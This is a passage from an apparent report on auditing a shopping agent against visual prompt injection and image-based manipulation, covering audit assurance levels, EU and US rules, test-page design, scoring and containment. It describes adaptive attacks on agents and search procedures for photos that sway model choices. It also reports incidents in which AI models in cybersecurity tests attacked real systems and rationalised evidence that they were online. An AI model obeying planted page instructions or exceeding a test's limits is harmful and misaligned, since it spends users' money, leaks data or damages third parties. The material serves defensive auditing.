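### How much assurance an audit gives

*Frontier AI Auditing* counts an assessment as an audit only if an outside party verifies the developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". This definition excludes in-house tests and researchers' tests of a product that anyone can buy.

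The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They range from the lowest level, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company says, to the highest, where the auditor should be able to detect deliberate deception. The right-hand column of this table applies the levels to Cartwright and is not part of the published scheme.

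| Level | What the scheme asks for | What it could mean for a visual audit |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months with one system; access to several versions, with safety filters on and off; some internal information | Run all three families of visual test, with the detector on and off, and trust the developer that customers will get the same version |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work; partial access to the system's internals; internal records and staff interviews | Also repeat a sample of the developer's own visual tests, look for unfavourable results that it left out, and confirm that the released agent matches the tested one |
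| AAL-3, high | A relationship lasting years; full access; extensive automatic monitoring | Also inspect the whole harness and rerun the visual tests whenever the model, harness or detector changes |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification, including of hardware, by several separate teams | Also keep tamper-evident records of screenshots and actions, and prove that no hidden version serves customers |

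The authors recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the leading edge. They estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that AAL-2 costs $1 million or more and that the two highest levels cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They count a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by the evaluation group METR among the first AAL-1 audits.

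Cartwright fits this scheme poorly. The paper concentrates on models whose weights are private, and it leaves out companies that deploy other people's systems without significantly extending them. Cartwright's developer might dispute that this exclusion applies to it, since it gave the model the ability to use a browser. Because Cartwright's weights are open, a small team could use them to compute adversarial images during an AAL-1 audit, even though full access normally belongs to AAL-3. The team would still have to trust the developer about everything else.

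AAL-1 seems a reasonable start for a shopping agent, and AAL-4 seems out of proportion. The most useful part of AAL-2 is probably the check that customers receive the version the auditor tested. If users complained about false alarms after the audit and the developer made Cartwright's detector less sensitive, the audit's result for planted instructions would no longer hold, even though the model was unchanged. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this configuration drift and recommends that findings lapse automatically once their assumptions fail. It also warns against auditing only a company's best-behaved product. If the developer sold a cheaper Cartwright with a smaller model, the audit would have to cover that version separately.

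### The EU's AI Act

According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover agents. The Act has no separate category for them. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary and has invited bids for technical work that includes evaluating their safety and security.

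The Act's strictest testing duties apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs outside assessment under other EU laws, or if its intended use is listed in the Act's Annex III. Euronews (2025) gives analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications as examples. Annex III does not list ordinary shopping.

An agent with many uses may still count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a broadly marketed system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed the agent sorting job applications. Developers make this assessment themselves, under the authorities' supervision. A recruitment agency that repurposed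 a shopping agent to shortlist applicants could become legally responsible as its provider. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk* (2026) explains that agents supplying data to a decision-making system count together with it as one system, so the agency could not avoid the rules by having one agent look at candidates' photos and another rank them. The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

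The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, but agents change so often that few are likely to stay exempt for long.

When the rules do apply, most providers will assess themselves. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes internal control, without a notified body, for every category in Annex III except biometrics. The requirements are meant to address poor robustness and vulnerability to attack, among other risks, but providers will have little detailed guidance unless the standards bodies speed up. Only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's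 *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

From December 2027, the developer of an agent that shortlists job applicants will probably have to test it for weaknesses that an outsider could exploit, such as text hidden in an applicant's photo. The developer of an agent that only shops would not have to test anything under these rules.

The Act's ban on AI systems that manipulate people in harmful ways already covers ordinary agents, and the European Commission thinks that agents may need safeguards to comply. So a developer might test whether Cartwright pressures its user, but the ban does not require a test of whether a page can manipulate Cartwright. Since August 2, 2026, an agent also has to tell people that they are dealing with AI, which involves no visual testing either.

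The 2026 amendments strengthened the Commission's AI Office, which now supervises most agents whose developer also made the underlying model. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 lets the office inspect premises, appoint outside auditors, and order a company to explain its system and provide access to it. Voluntary testers have no such enforceable rights. But the office can use these powers only to enforce duties in the Act, which imposes few on an ordinary shopping agent. National authorities would supervise Cartwright in most cases, because someone else made its model.

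The most promising case is an agent built into a very large online platform. The AI Office supervises such an agent regardless of who made the model, and starts from the risk assessments and audits that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires of these platforms. If a marketplace of that size built Cartwright into its site, one party would have to assess the platform's risks and another would have to audit its compliance. The assessment and audit could include visual tests, but the amendments do not mention any, so the marketplace might satisfy its auditor without them.

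Providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to the AI Office if it supervises them, and otherwise to national authorities. If a shopping agent bought thousands of unwanted warranties, this duty would apply only if the agent counted as high-risk.

### The EU's code for general-purpose models

A separate code of practice, which developers may choose to sign, comes closer to requiring outside tests. Its safety chapter covers the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must let qualified independent evaluators assess these models unless the model is already proven to be as safe as a comparable one or the company cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

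Under the code, evaluators should get adequate access, which may include the model's gradients and the version with the fewest safety measures. An auditor can use gradients to compute how to alter each pixel to make an adversarial image. The code could therefore provide suitable access for a visual audit, although that access is meant for another purpose. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the four risks that need particular attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An evaluator might use planted instructions to study how an agent could carry out a cyberattack, but the effect of a kettle photo that shifts purchases by $4 is far smaller in scale.

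The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also states that the chapter is relevant only to providers of such models and not to AI systems. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model has no duties under the chapter. Signatories also need an internal check. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), they must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and give the people responsible enough money, information and computing power. The assurance team could run visual audits, though the code does not require this.

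The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has so far mainly held technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers when these are not enough.

### State laws and federal proposals in the United States

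California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including how they use outside evaluators. A risk is catastrophic under the law if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, among other conditions. If an agent cost each of 10 million users $4, the $40 million loss would be spread over millions of separate purchases, and SB 53 would not require anyone to test for it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but an unwanted purchase does not count as one.

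New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. *Frontier AI Auditing* groups the two laws when comparing the risks that different rules cover, and finds that they only partly cover unintended system behaviour, while the EU's code covers it fully. New York's law would not lead to a visual test of a shopping agent either.

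At the federal level, CAISI's hijacking tests provide a method that others can adopt. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. NIST standards are generally voluntary, so nobody has to test an agent because of this work, but a retailer could write a NIST method into its contract with Cartwright's developer.

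Three proposals in Congress would go further, though none is law. The news outlet Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up a regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department, create evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but their effects on shopping agents would differ.

- **FRONTIER Act.** Representative Lori Trahan's bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would not by itself require a visual test.
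- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The regulator could ask how the model handles hostile screenshots, but a shopping agent built on an older model would probably escape review.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The liability could give developers a reason to test. For instance, a seller might sue after a planted message made agents avoid its products, if a court accepted that as harm to a third party.

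Insurers and large customers may ask for visual tests before any legislature does. Some insurers exclude AI-related harm because they cannot estimate it, and *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that audits could supply the data they need to offer cover. It also recommends that governments require audits of the frontier systems they buy. For Cartwright, a retailer could similarly refuse to offer the agent until someone other than its developer has tested it on pages like the retailer's own.

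## Building the test pages

The auditor can test Cartwright on an invented shop, on saved copies of real pages or on the live web, but none of these is ideal.

| Environment | Realism | Repeatability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented site | Often too tidy | Every run can start from the same page | No real shop or seller is involved |
| Saved copy | Looks like the real page, but only the recorded parts work | The same page each time | Clicks change nothing on the real site |
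| Live web | The pages that customers' agents will meet | Pages change, and many sites block bots | Orders, messages and payments are real |

### Invented sites, saved copies and the live web

An invented site gives the auditor the most control. *WebPageBench* (2026) has six, including a marketplace and a grocery service. Its developers modelled them on popular platforms but removed the branding so that a model could not rely on prior knowledge of the originals. They removed the book covers in the same step. A visual audit could not do this, because it tests how an agent responds to images.

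Invented sites also tend to lack pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays, which makes agents look more robust than they are (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026, *WebForge*). The WebForge system uses AI models to build small websites and deliberately adds these disturbances. It generated 1,260 tasks, but only 934 passed a final check in which an agent replayed the solution in a real browser. An auditor who generates pages this way can expect about a quarter of them to be broken.

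*ShopGym* (2026) measures how well an invented shop can stand in for a real one, using twins that resemble real shops in look and structure but have made-up contents. Three models had similar success rates on the real shops and the twins. Yet when GPT-5 attempted matching tasks on both, the outcome differed in 26.8% of the matched runs. Some of that is probably chance, since an agent can succeed and then fail on the same page. A twin therefore seems reasonably useful for estimating an agent's average performance, but unreliable for predicting what it will do on a particular page.

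Saved copies look more like real websites. For *WARC-Bench* (2025), Srivastava, Li and colleagues recorded 29 real websites in archive files, which store a page's code, its images and the server's responses. Each run gets its own copy, and nothing the agent does reaches the real site. But the replay covers only what somebody recorded, so if nobody went through the checkout while recording, Cartwright will get an error there. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, has the same gap and, according to *TimeWarp* (2026), also limits how fast anyone can request pages.

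The extra realism can change the scores. The best model that Srivastava and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4, completed 84% of the development tasks on synthetic pages, 82% of those on real pages, and 65% of a separate test set that used only real pages. The tasks differed too, so the pages may not explain the whole drop.

Controlled tests are hard to run on the live web. In the *WebHarbor* (2026) experiments, bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in one live-web benchmark, and website changes had made 22% of the tasks in another outdated. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), constant change also makes it difficult to verify automatically that an agent has succeeded. Auditors also aren't allowed to plant a hostile pop-up in someone else's online shop to test how an agent responds.

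Some researchers combine the approaches. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used screenshots of ten real websites as backgrounds and placed a working pop-up on top. The result looks real and never changes. However, a picture of a shop has no working search box, so the agent has few ways to continue its task and may click the pop-up more readily than on a real site.

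There is no standard mix of invented, saved and live pages. For Cartwright, it would be sensible to run most of the tests on an invented shop with a working search, cart and checkout, filled with realistic photos and clutter. The auditor could then repeat the most important tests on saved copies of real pages, and use the live web only to check that the invented shop resembles real ones.

### Matched pairs

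A matched pair is two pages that are identical except for the feature being tested, such as the background of one kettle's photo. An edit can easily change more than that feature. Software that replaces a plain background with a sunlit kitchen may also make the kettle look shinier or larger, so a person should compare the two photos. For a browser-use agent, the auditor should also compare the two lists of page elements, because the photo's file name or description may have changed too.

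In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 38,675 matched pairs of pages to study planted instructions. One page in each pair contains the instruction and the other does not. They wanted close matches because a detector trained on hostile pages from one source and harmless pages from another may learn only to tell the sources apart.

1. They collected about 1.15 million pages that a browser agent had read for its users between September 2025 and September 2026, and that automatic filters had picked out as suspicious.
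2. They removed duplicates, masked personal data and had three AI models judge each page twice. A page stayed if at least four of the six votes found an instruction meant to divert an agent, which left 58,036 pages.
3. Another model replaced the names, brands and addresses on each page with fictional ones.
4. They put the original instruction, word for word, into one copy of the rewritten page and left it out of the other. Both copies came with the same user task.
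5. They converted every page into four forms, including a screenshot and an accessibility tree, and checked that the instruction appeared in all of them. If it did not, they moved it elsewhere on the page and tried again.

These steps and a final review left 32,187 pairs with instructions from real websites. The other 6,488 pairs use instructions from an earlier benchmark.

Chen and colleagues did this because the mix of attacks on real websites may differ from the mix that researchers invent, so a good benchmark score may not carry over to real use. They direct this warning at earlier benchmarks, but it partly applies to their own. Their collection contains only instructions that a filter flagged, so attacks that got past the filters are missing. In about 96% of the instructions, the demand is explicit. The benchmark's list of 18 places where instructions appear on a page includes paragraphs,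 comments and shared documents, but not pop-ups or product photos. For Cartwright, the auditor would have to make pages with instructions in those places.

A fixed set of pages also understates what a determined attacker could do. Chen and colleagues replayed the instructions unchanged against seven models acting as agents, and the instructions succeeded in at most 4% of tasks. An automated attacker then revised the instructions after each failure, for up to 64 attempts, and the success rate rose to between 31% and 95%, depending on the model. The auditor therefore needs a way to revise hostile pages during the audit.

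Whether a model receives a page as text or as an image also matters. GPT-5.4 nano distinguished hostile pages from harmless ones with 75% accuracy when it read the accessibility tree, but only 59% from screenshots, where guessing would give 50%. Results from a text version of a page may therefore not hold for an agent that sees a screenshot.

### Recording what the agent did

A model's answers can differ from its actions, so reading what it wrote is the quickest way to score a run but can mislead. Chen and colleagues asked models directly whether pages contained an attack, and separately gave them tasks to carry out on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, it had flagged the page as an attack when asked.

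A log of events is more reliable than an AI judge. The sites in *WebPageBench* record what happens on them, and a program compares this record with the conditions for success. This avoids the kind of error reported in *AdvSim2Real* (2026), where an AI judge reviewed 1,800 runs on text-based pages and accepted between 7.5% and 10.4% of those that failed a strict check in the browser. The judge never rejected a run that passed, so all its mistakes made the agent look more capable than it was.

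A single yes-or-no result also hides how far an attack got. Zhang and colleagues record three stages for attacks that lead the agent to a page the attacker controls.

- **Diversion.** The agent reaches the attacker's page.
- **Engagement.** The agent tries to interact with that page, for instance by clicking or typing. Scrolling, waiting and going back do not count, but a click on empty space does.
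- **Compromise.** The agent does what the attacker wanted. Depending on the attack, it requests a harmful file, grants a permission or types something into a fake sign-in page.

If a safeguard raises an alarm or blocks an action, the run ends. Zhang and colleagues compute all three rates from page addresses, the agent's actions and the server's log of requests, so they need no AI judge. One criterion is loose because it counts any text typed into the sign-in page as a compromise, even a wrong password.

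The three rates do not always fall from one stage to the next. A browser-use agent without safeguards had an engagement rate of 84.7% but a compromise rate of 89.3%. The compromise rate was higher because 180 of the 540 runs used a button that downloaded a file immediately, without opening an attacker's page. Those runs count only towards compromise, and the attack succeeded in all of them. The 89.3% rate amounts to about 482 successes, so the attack succeeded in about 302 of the other 360 runs, or 84%. An auditor should therefore report each type of attack separately.

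Other visual tests need their own stages. For example, if a shop pushes an unwanted warranty, the auditor could record whether Cartwright opens the offer, adds the warranty to the cart and pays for it.

### How far to trust an AI judge

Some outcomes leave no clear trace in a log, so auditors may want a vision-language model to judge them. *CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) tested five models as judges. Each model received the user's task and the final screenshot, then output a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task, with a confidence level. The study compared these verdicts with the official results of three benchmarks of desktop tasks, one each for Mac, Windows and Linux. The table gives the share of correct verdicts.

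| Judge | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 71% | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87% | 68% | 73% |
| InternVL-2-8B | 85% | 69% | 72% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 82% | 66% | 68% |

Even the best judge on the Windows tasks got one verdict in four wrong. With errors that common, an auditor could easily miss a photo background that changes Cartwright's choice in 5% of runs.

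The judges also disagreed with one another. Sumyk and Kosovan measured this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of runs on which two judges agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed most, and every pair of judges agreed less on the Windows and Linux tasks than on the Mac ones. The accuracy figures also imply a minimum amount of disagreement. On the Windows tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 75% of the time and LLaVA 66%, so they must have given different verdicts in at least 9% of runs.

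All five judges are more than two years old, and current models would probably do better. But no model can judge what the final screenshot leaves out. An order confirmation might show the kettle at the top and the warranty further down, out of view. Sumyk and Kosovan tested only whether judges can recognise a completed task, not whether they can recognise a harmful one, which matters more for an audit.

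### Telling a plan from a habit

An agent can do the right thing on a test page for the wrong reason. In *Choosing What to Observe*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a test that exposes this. The model must answer a question with two possible answers from a form that contains two price tables and a routing field that shows which table holds the answer. It can read only a limited number of these regions before it answers.

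A model with two reads should read the routing field and then the table it names, which always gives the right answer. If it has only one read, it should open either table. Half the time this is the right table, and otherwise the model guesses, so the expected accuracy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. Using the single read on the routing field gives only 50%, because the model cannot open a table afterwards and has to guess.

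A model that plans ahead reads the routing field first when it is allowed two reads and a table first when it is allowed one. A model that always reads the routing field first makes the same choice when it has two reads. To tell the two apart, Liu and colleagues ran each test with both read budgets and changed nothing else. Five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) each took 40 of these paired tests, and none switched correctly in any of them. Two of the five read the routing field first every time. GPT-5 mini switched correctly in all 48 of its pairs, so the test can be passed.

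The comparison between the open-weight models and GPT-5 mini is not quite fair, because the open-weight models answered without reasoning first, while GPT-5 mini ran with its usual settings. The main tests also described the form in text, so they measure planning more than vision. GPT-4.1's results suggest that images may matter too. It made the right switch in 44 of 48 pairs when given only a text description, and in none when also given the image.

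A visual audit can borrow the idea by including pairs in which the agent's choice ought to change. If Cartwright always bought the first kettle on the page, it would pass every test of photo backgrounds, because no background would affect its choice. The auditor can catch this by raising the first kettle's price from $34 to $44, which is over the user's limit of $40. An agent that follows the request will switch to the $38 kettle. An agent that closes every pop-up will resist the hostile ones, but it will also close a notice that the kettle has been recalled. It also helps to vary the number of steps the harness allows, since an agent that compares both kettles when it has 20 steps may buy the first one when it has five.

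### Keeping the tests contained

Several AI models broke into real computer systems in 2026 during tests that were supposed to be simulations. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents involving its Claude models. In these cybersecurity exercises, the models had to break into an invented target. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its invented target.

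Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributed the incidents mainly to the test set-up. By September, the company had concluded that the models were also at fault because they had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had taken reckless steps to finish the task. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. An auditor should therefore not rely on an agent to notice or stop when a test reaches the real internet.

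Deliberately leaving the connection open is also risky. In a July test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, and one agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute's general security monitoring detected the activity, because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself.

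A shopping test is much less dangerous. The agents in these incidents were told to break into something and ran without their usual safeguards, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But Cartwright can spend money and send personal data, and a visual audit shows it pages meant to make it do both. The precautions proposed below are based partly on the rules for outside testers in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

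- **Dummy accounts.** Cartwright shops as an invented customer, with a made-up address and a card number that no bank will charge. Testers never use their own browsers, which may be logged in to real accounts.
- **Harmless endpoints.** Every hostile link leads to a server that the auditor controls. Zhang and colleagues did this, and also used fake sign-in details and harmless files. The auditor should register the web addresses of the invented shops, so that none of them can belong to a real company.
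- **Checked isolation.** Before each batch of runs, the auditor tries to reach an outside website from the test machine and confirms that the attempt fails. Anthropic's rules allow one outside connection, to the model itself. Cartwright's model is open, so it can run inside the sealed network and may not need even that.
- **Tasks that work.** A sealed network can break a page that loads its photos or checkout from elsewhere, and agents tend to look for other routes when a task is impossible. Someone should buy the kettle by hand first.
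- **Live monitoring.** A program stops the run if the agent tries to contact any address that is not on the auditor's list.

Anthropic also wants every prompt to state what is off limits, and to phrase it as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than a claim that there is no access. This makes sense for a cybersecurity exercise but could distort a visual audit. If the auditor told Cartwright to stay inside the shop, it might ignore a hostile ad that it would have clicked for a customer. It is better to enforce the limit through the network and keep the user's request as a customer would write it.

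The auditor cannot seal off runs on the live web. In those runs, Cartwright should only look at pages and should have no account or payment details, and a person should watch and be able to stop it.

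## Testing whether an item's appearance changes the agent's choice

An auditor can test for visual preferences, such as a tendency to choose the kettle in the sunlit kitchen, by counting how often the agent picks an item before and after its appearance changes. Two large studies have done this, one by changing photos and the other by changing the design of the page around them. Both changes shifted agents' choices a lot, though the results seem to conflict on how much the image itself matters.

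### Searching for a photo that wins

No auditor can try every combination of background, angle and light. Cherep and colleagues therefore let AI models search for edits that work. For a product photo, their most successful procedure goes like this:

1. An image-editing model receives the original photo and a request to make the product more appealing while keeping the product itself exactly the same. It produces two competing versions.
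2. Three AI judges compare the versions and pick the one they would recommend. Each judge sees the pair twice, the second time in reverse order. If its two answers disagree, its vote does not count.
3. Each judge also describes what would have made it choose the other version.
4. Another model turns these comments into several new editing instructions. The editing model carries them out, and the best of the new photos replaces the losing version. The winning version stays.
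5. The contest repeats until the votes split about evenly or 30 rounds have passed. On average it ended after 17.

All three judges were the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, with different instructions. Cherep and colleagues also tried two other searches. The first keeps a single best photo and tests each new edit against it. The second revises the editing instruction in response to written criticism, without comparing pictures. When nine models chose between the final photos from all three searches, they picked photos from this second search 13% to 31% of the time, compared with 54% to 77% for the procedure above. An auditor who had used only the weakest search would have badly underestimated the problem. A low result in this kind of test can mean either that the agent is robust or that the search was poor.

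### From choices to a scale

Cherep and colleagues do not ask a model what it likes. They infer its preferences from what it picks, an approach that economists call revealed preference. They assume that each image has a utility *U*, a number for how strongly it attracts the model, and that the image with the higher utility wins more often:

*P*(A over B) = σ(*U*(A) − *U*(B)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

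If the two utilities are equal, each image wins half the time. If the sunlit photo wins 75% of its contests with the plain one, the odds are 3 to 1 and the formula gives a utility gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. A 90% win rate means odds of 9 to 1 and a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, which is twice as large. Only the gaps between utilities are meaningful, because the scale has no natural zero.

An auditor can check whether the formula fits. If photo A beats photo B 75% of the time, and B beats photo C 75% of the time, the utility gaps add up to 2.2 and A should beat C about 90% of the time. If A beats C only 60% of the time, a single scale does not describe the model's choices. Cherep and colleagues use the formula to define the goal of their search, but they report shares of choices rather than a utility for each photo.

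Real shops show more than two products at once. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to pages of eight products. The probability that the agent picks product *j* is *e* raised to the power *U*(*j*), the product's utility, divided by the sum of the same expression over all eight products. Each utility has separate terms for the product, its price, rating and number of reviews, its position on the page, and tags such as "Sponsored". For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row instead of the bottom row added 1.22 to a product's utility, slightly more than the sunlit photo added in the example above, so a test of photos has to control for position.

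### What nine models chose

Cherep and colleagues ran their searches on 100 images for each of four tasks: choosing a product, a house, a job candidate and a hotel. The candidates were computer-generated people, and the houses all had similar prices. Nine models then chose between pairs of different items, such as an edited photo of one bag and the original photo of another. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and inconsistent answers did not count.

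The table shows the share of contests won by each kind of photo from the search described above, averaged over the four tasks. An average photo wins 50%. The last row shows the choices of human participants.

| Chooser | Original photo | After one simple edit | After the full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 22.4% | 57.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 56.5% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.5% | 53.2% | 72.3% |
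| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.3% | 53.3% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28.4% | 56.1% | 69.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29.0% | 54.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.4% | 56.4% | 67.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.4% | 53.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.6% | 56.8% | 67.3% |
| People | 28.9% | 58.8% | 66.3% |

Most of the shift came from the simple edit, which anyone could make by asking an image-editing app for a more appealing photo. Across tasks and search methods, this edit raised an item's probability of being chosen by roughly 0.2 to 0.4. The two better searches often added another 0.1 to 0.3.

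Every model's choices shifted strongly, with the gap between original and optimised photos ranging from 35 percentage points for GPT-5.2 to 51 for Qwen3-VL. Among the three OpenAI models, the gap shrinks from GPT-4o to GPT-5 Mini to GPT-5.2, but Gemini 3 Pro is barely steadier than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. All nine models are older than today's leading ones, so an auditor cannot assume that the figures apply to those newer models.

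Edits that the search found with Gemini 3 Flash also worked on the other eight models, and the gap was even larger on two of them. A seller could therefore prepare photos with one model and use them on agents that run on another. The best photos still differ somewhat between models. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, preferred the results of the search that keeps a single best photo. It would make sense for Cartwright to use the agent's own model as the judge, then place the winning photos in the test shop and run the whole agent.

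The three searches arrived at similar edits:

- **Products** moved from plain backgrounds into furnished rooms, kitchens or gardens, with warm light, plants and other props, and sometimes a person's hands.
- **Houses** appeared at dusk with lit windows, tidy lawns and flower beds, and lost their power lines and parked cars.
- **Hotels** gained plants, velvet and marble furniture, amber light and well-dressed guests.
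- **Job candidates** got business suits, office backgrounds, smiles and tighter framing.

The full study took more than 1.8 million requests to AI models and produced over 125,000 images, more than most audits could afford. A cheaper option is to put the themes above into one editing instruction and skip the search. Cherep and colleagues tried this on 20 new photos per task, and in three of the four tasks the edited photos did significantly better than photos with simple edits. Products were the exception, apparently because items as different as backpacks and beds need different settings. With a separate instruction for each product category, the edited photos won 59% of their contests and the simple edits won 56%, a difference that could be due to chance.

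### Changing the page and leaving the content alone

An ordinary seller can change a photo, but the shop's owner can also change the colour, size and position of a whole listing. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested these changes on saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and the news site NPR. On each page, they altered only the styling code that controls the first item's appearance and position, so its text and links stayed the same. The 48 variants included an orange background, larger text, a blurred photo and a position at the end of the list.

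Four computer-use agents then looked for the best laptop, hotel or article on the page and clicked one item. They could scroll freely, and each agent repeated the task 50 times for each variant. Yu and colleagues compared how often the agent clicked the altered item with how often it clicked the original.

Some of the differences were large. GLM-4.1V-9B clicked the original item in 28% of trials and the same item on a green background in 77%. OpenAI's computer-use agent clicked the original item in 36% of trials, compared with 50% when the background was orange and 0.8% when the item was at the end of the list. Qwen3-VL-8B's click rate rose from 32% to 68% when the item's box was enlarged by half.

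Yu and colleagues conclude that background colour, item size, position and the clarity of the whole listing matter a lot, while fonts, text colour and the sharpness of the photo matter little. This is a fair summary of the averages, but some agents don't fit it. UI-TARS 7B clicked an item with 24-pixel text in 41% of trials, up from 26%, and its five most successful variants all changed the font or font size. Qwen3-VL-8B's rate fell from 32% to 6% when the photo was slightly blurred. Background colour can also reduce clicks, as when a purple background cut GLM-4.1V-9B's rate to 6%.

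The study's significance tests also make the division between the two groups less clear. The effects of larger text and several fonts are significant at the usual threshold across agents and sites, while those of the enlarged boxes and the green background are not. Fifty trials also leave a wide margin of error, calculated in the section on interpreting results. The effects of position and of an orange background are among the best supported. For Cartwright, the auditor should test fonts and photo sharpness too, since an average over four other agents may not apply to it.

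Yu and colleagues also checked whether the agent's written reasoning mentioned the altered item. For OpenAI's agent, mentions fell from 65% of trials to 15% when the item moved to the end, perhaps because the agent often didn't scroll far enough to see it. GLM-4.1V-9B clicked the green item in 77% of trials but mentioned it in only 40%. An auditor relying on that agent's explanations would have missed much of colour's influence.

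### Why the two studies disagree about images

Changing a photo's sharpness is different from changing its staging. Blur removes detail, while the edits in the other study added a kitchen, a plant or a hand. An agent could ignore slight blur in a picture of a kettle and still respond to the kitchen around it.

The models also had different information. Cherep and colleagues showed them two photos and no prices, ratings or descriptions, so they could judge almost only by appearance. Yu and colleagues' agents could also read about each item, and seem to have relied on the text. OpenAI's agent clicked the item in 23% of trials when the lightest blur covered only the photo, but in 6% when the same blur covered the whole listing, including its text.

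This suggests that photo edits would have a smaller effect on a full product page, where the agent can compare prices and reviews, than in direct comparisons between photos. Neither study tested edited photos on a full product page. The studies also used different models, and three of Yu and colleagues' four agents ran on small open ones.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) put improved photos on product cards with a name, price, rating and description. They rendered two cards side by side as a screenshot, gave both the same price and asked a vision model to choose. It picked the first card every time. Even when one product cost 30% more than the other, the model picked the first card in 78% of trials. In a separate test, the model rated the improved photo as slightly more premium, so it could perceive the difference. The experiment could not show whether the photo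 would have affected a purchase, because the card's position determined the model's choice.

### Keeping position and labels out of the result

Showing each pair in both orders keeps a position bias from being mistaken for a visual preference, but discarding inconsistent answers can overstate the effect of a photo. Suppose a model sees 100 pairs in both orders. It picks the optimised photo both times in 35 pairs, the original both times in 5, and whichever comes first in 60. Without the inconsistent pairs, the optimised photo wins 35 of 40, or 88%. If all 200 answers count, it wins 65%. The first figure measures how often the model prefers the optimised photo when its choice doesn't depend on order. The second is closer to what a seller would gain in a shop that shuffles its listings. An auditor should report both, along with the number of inconsistent pairs.

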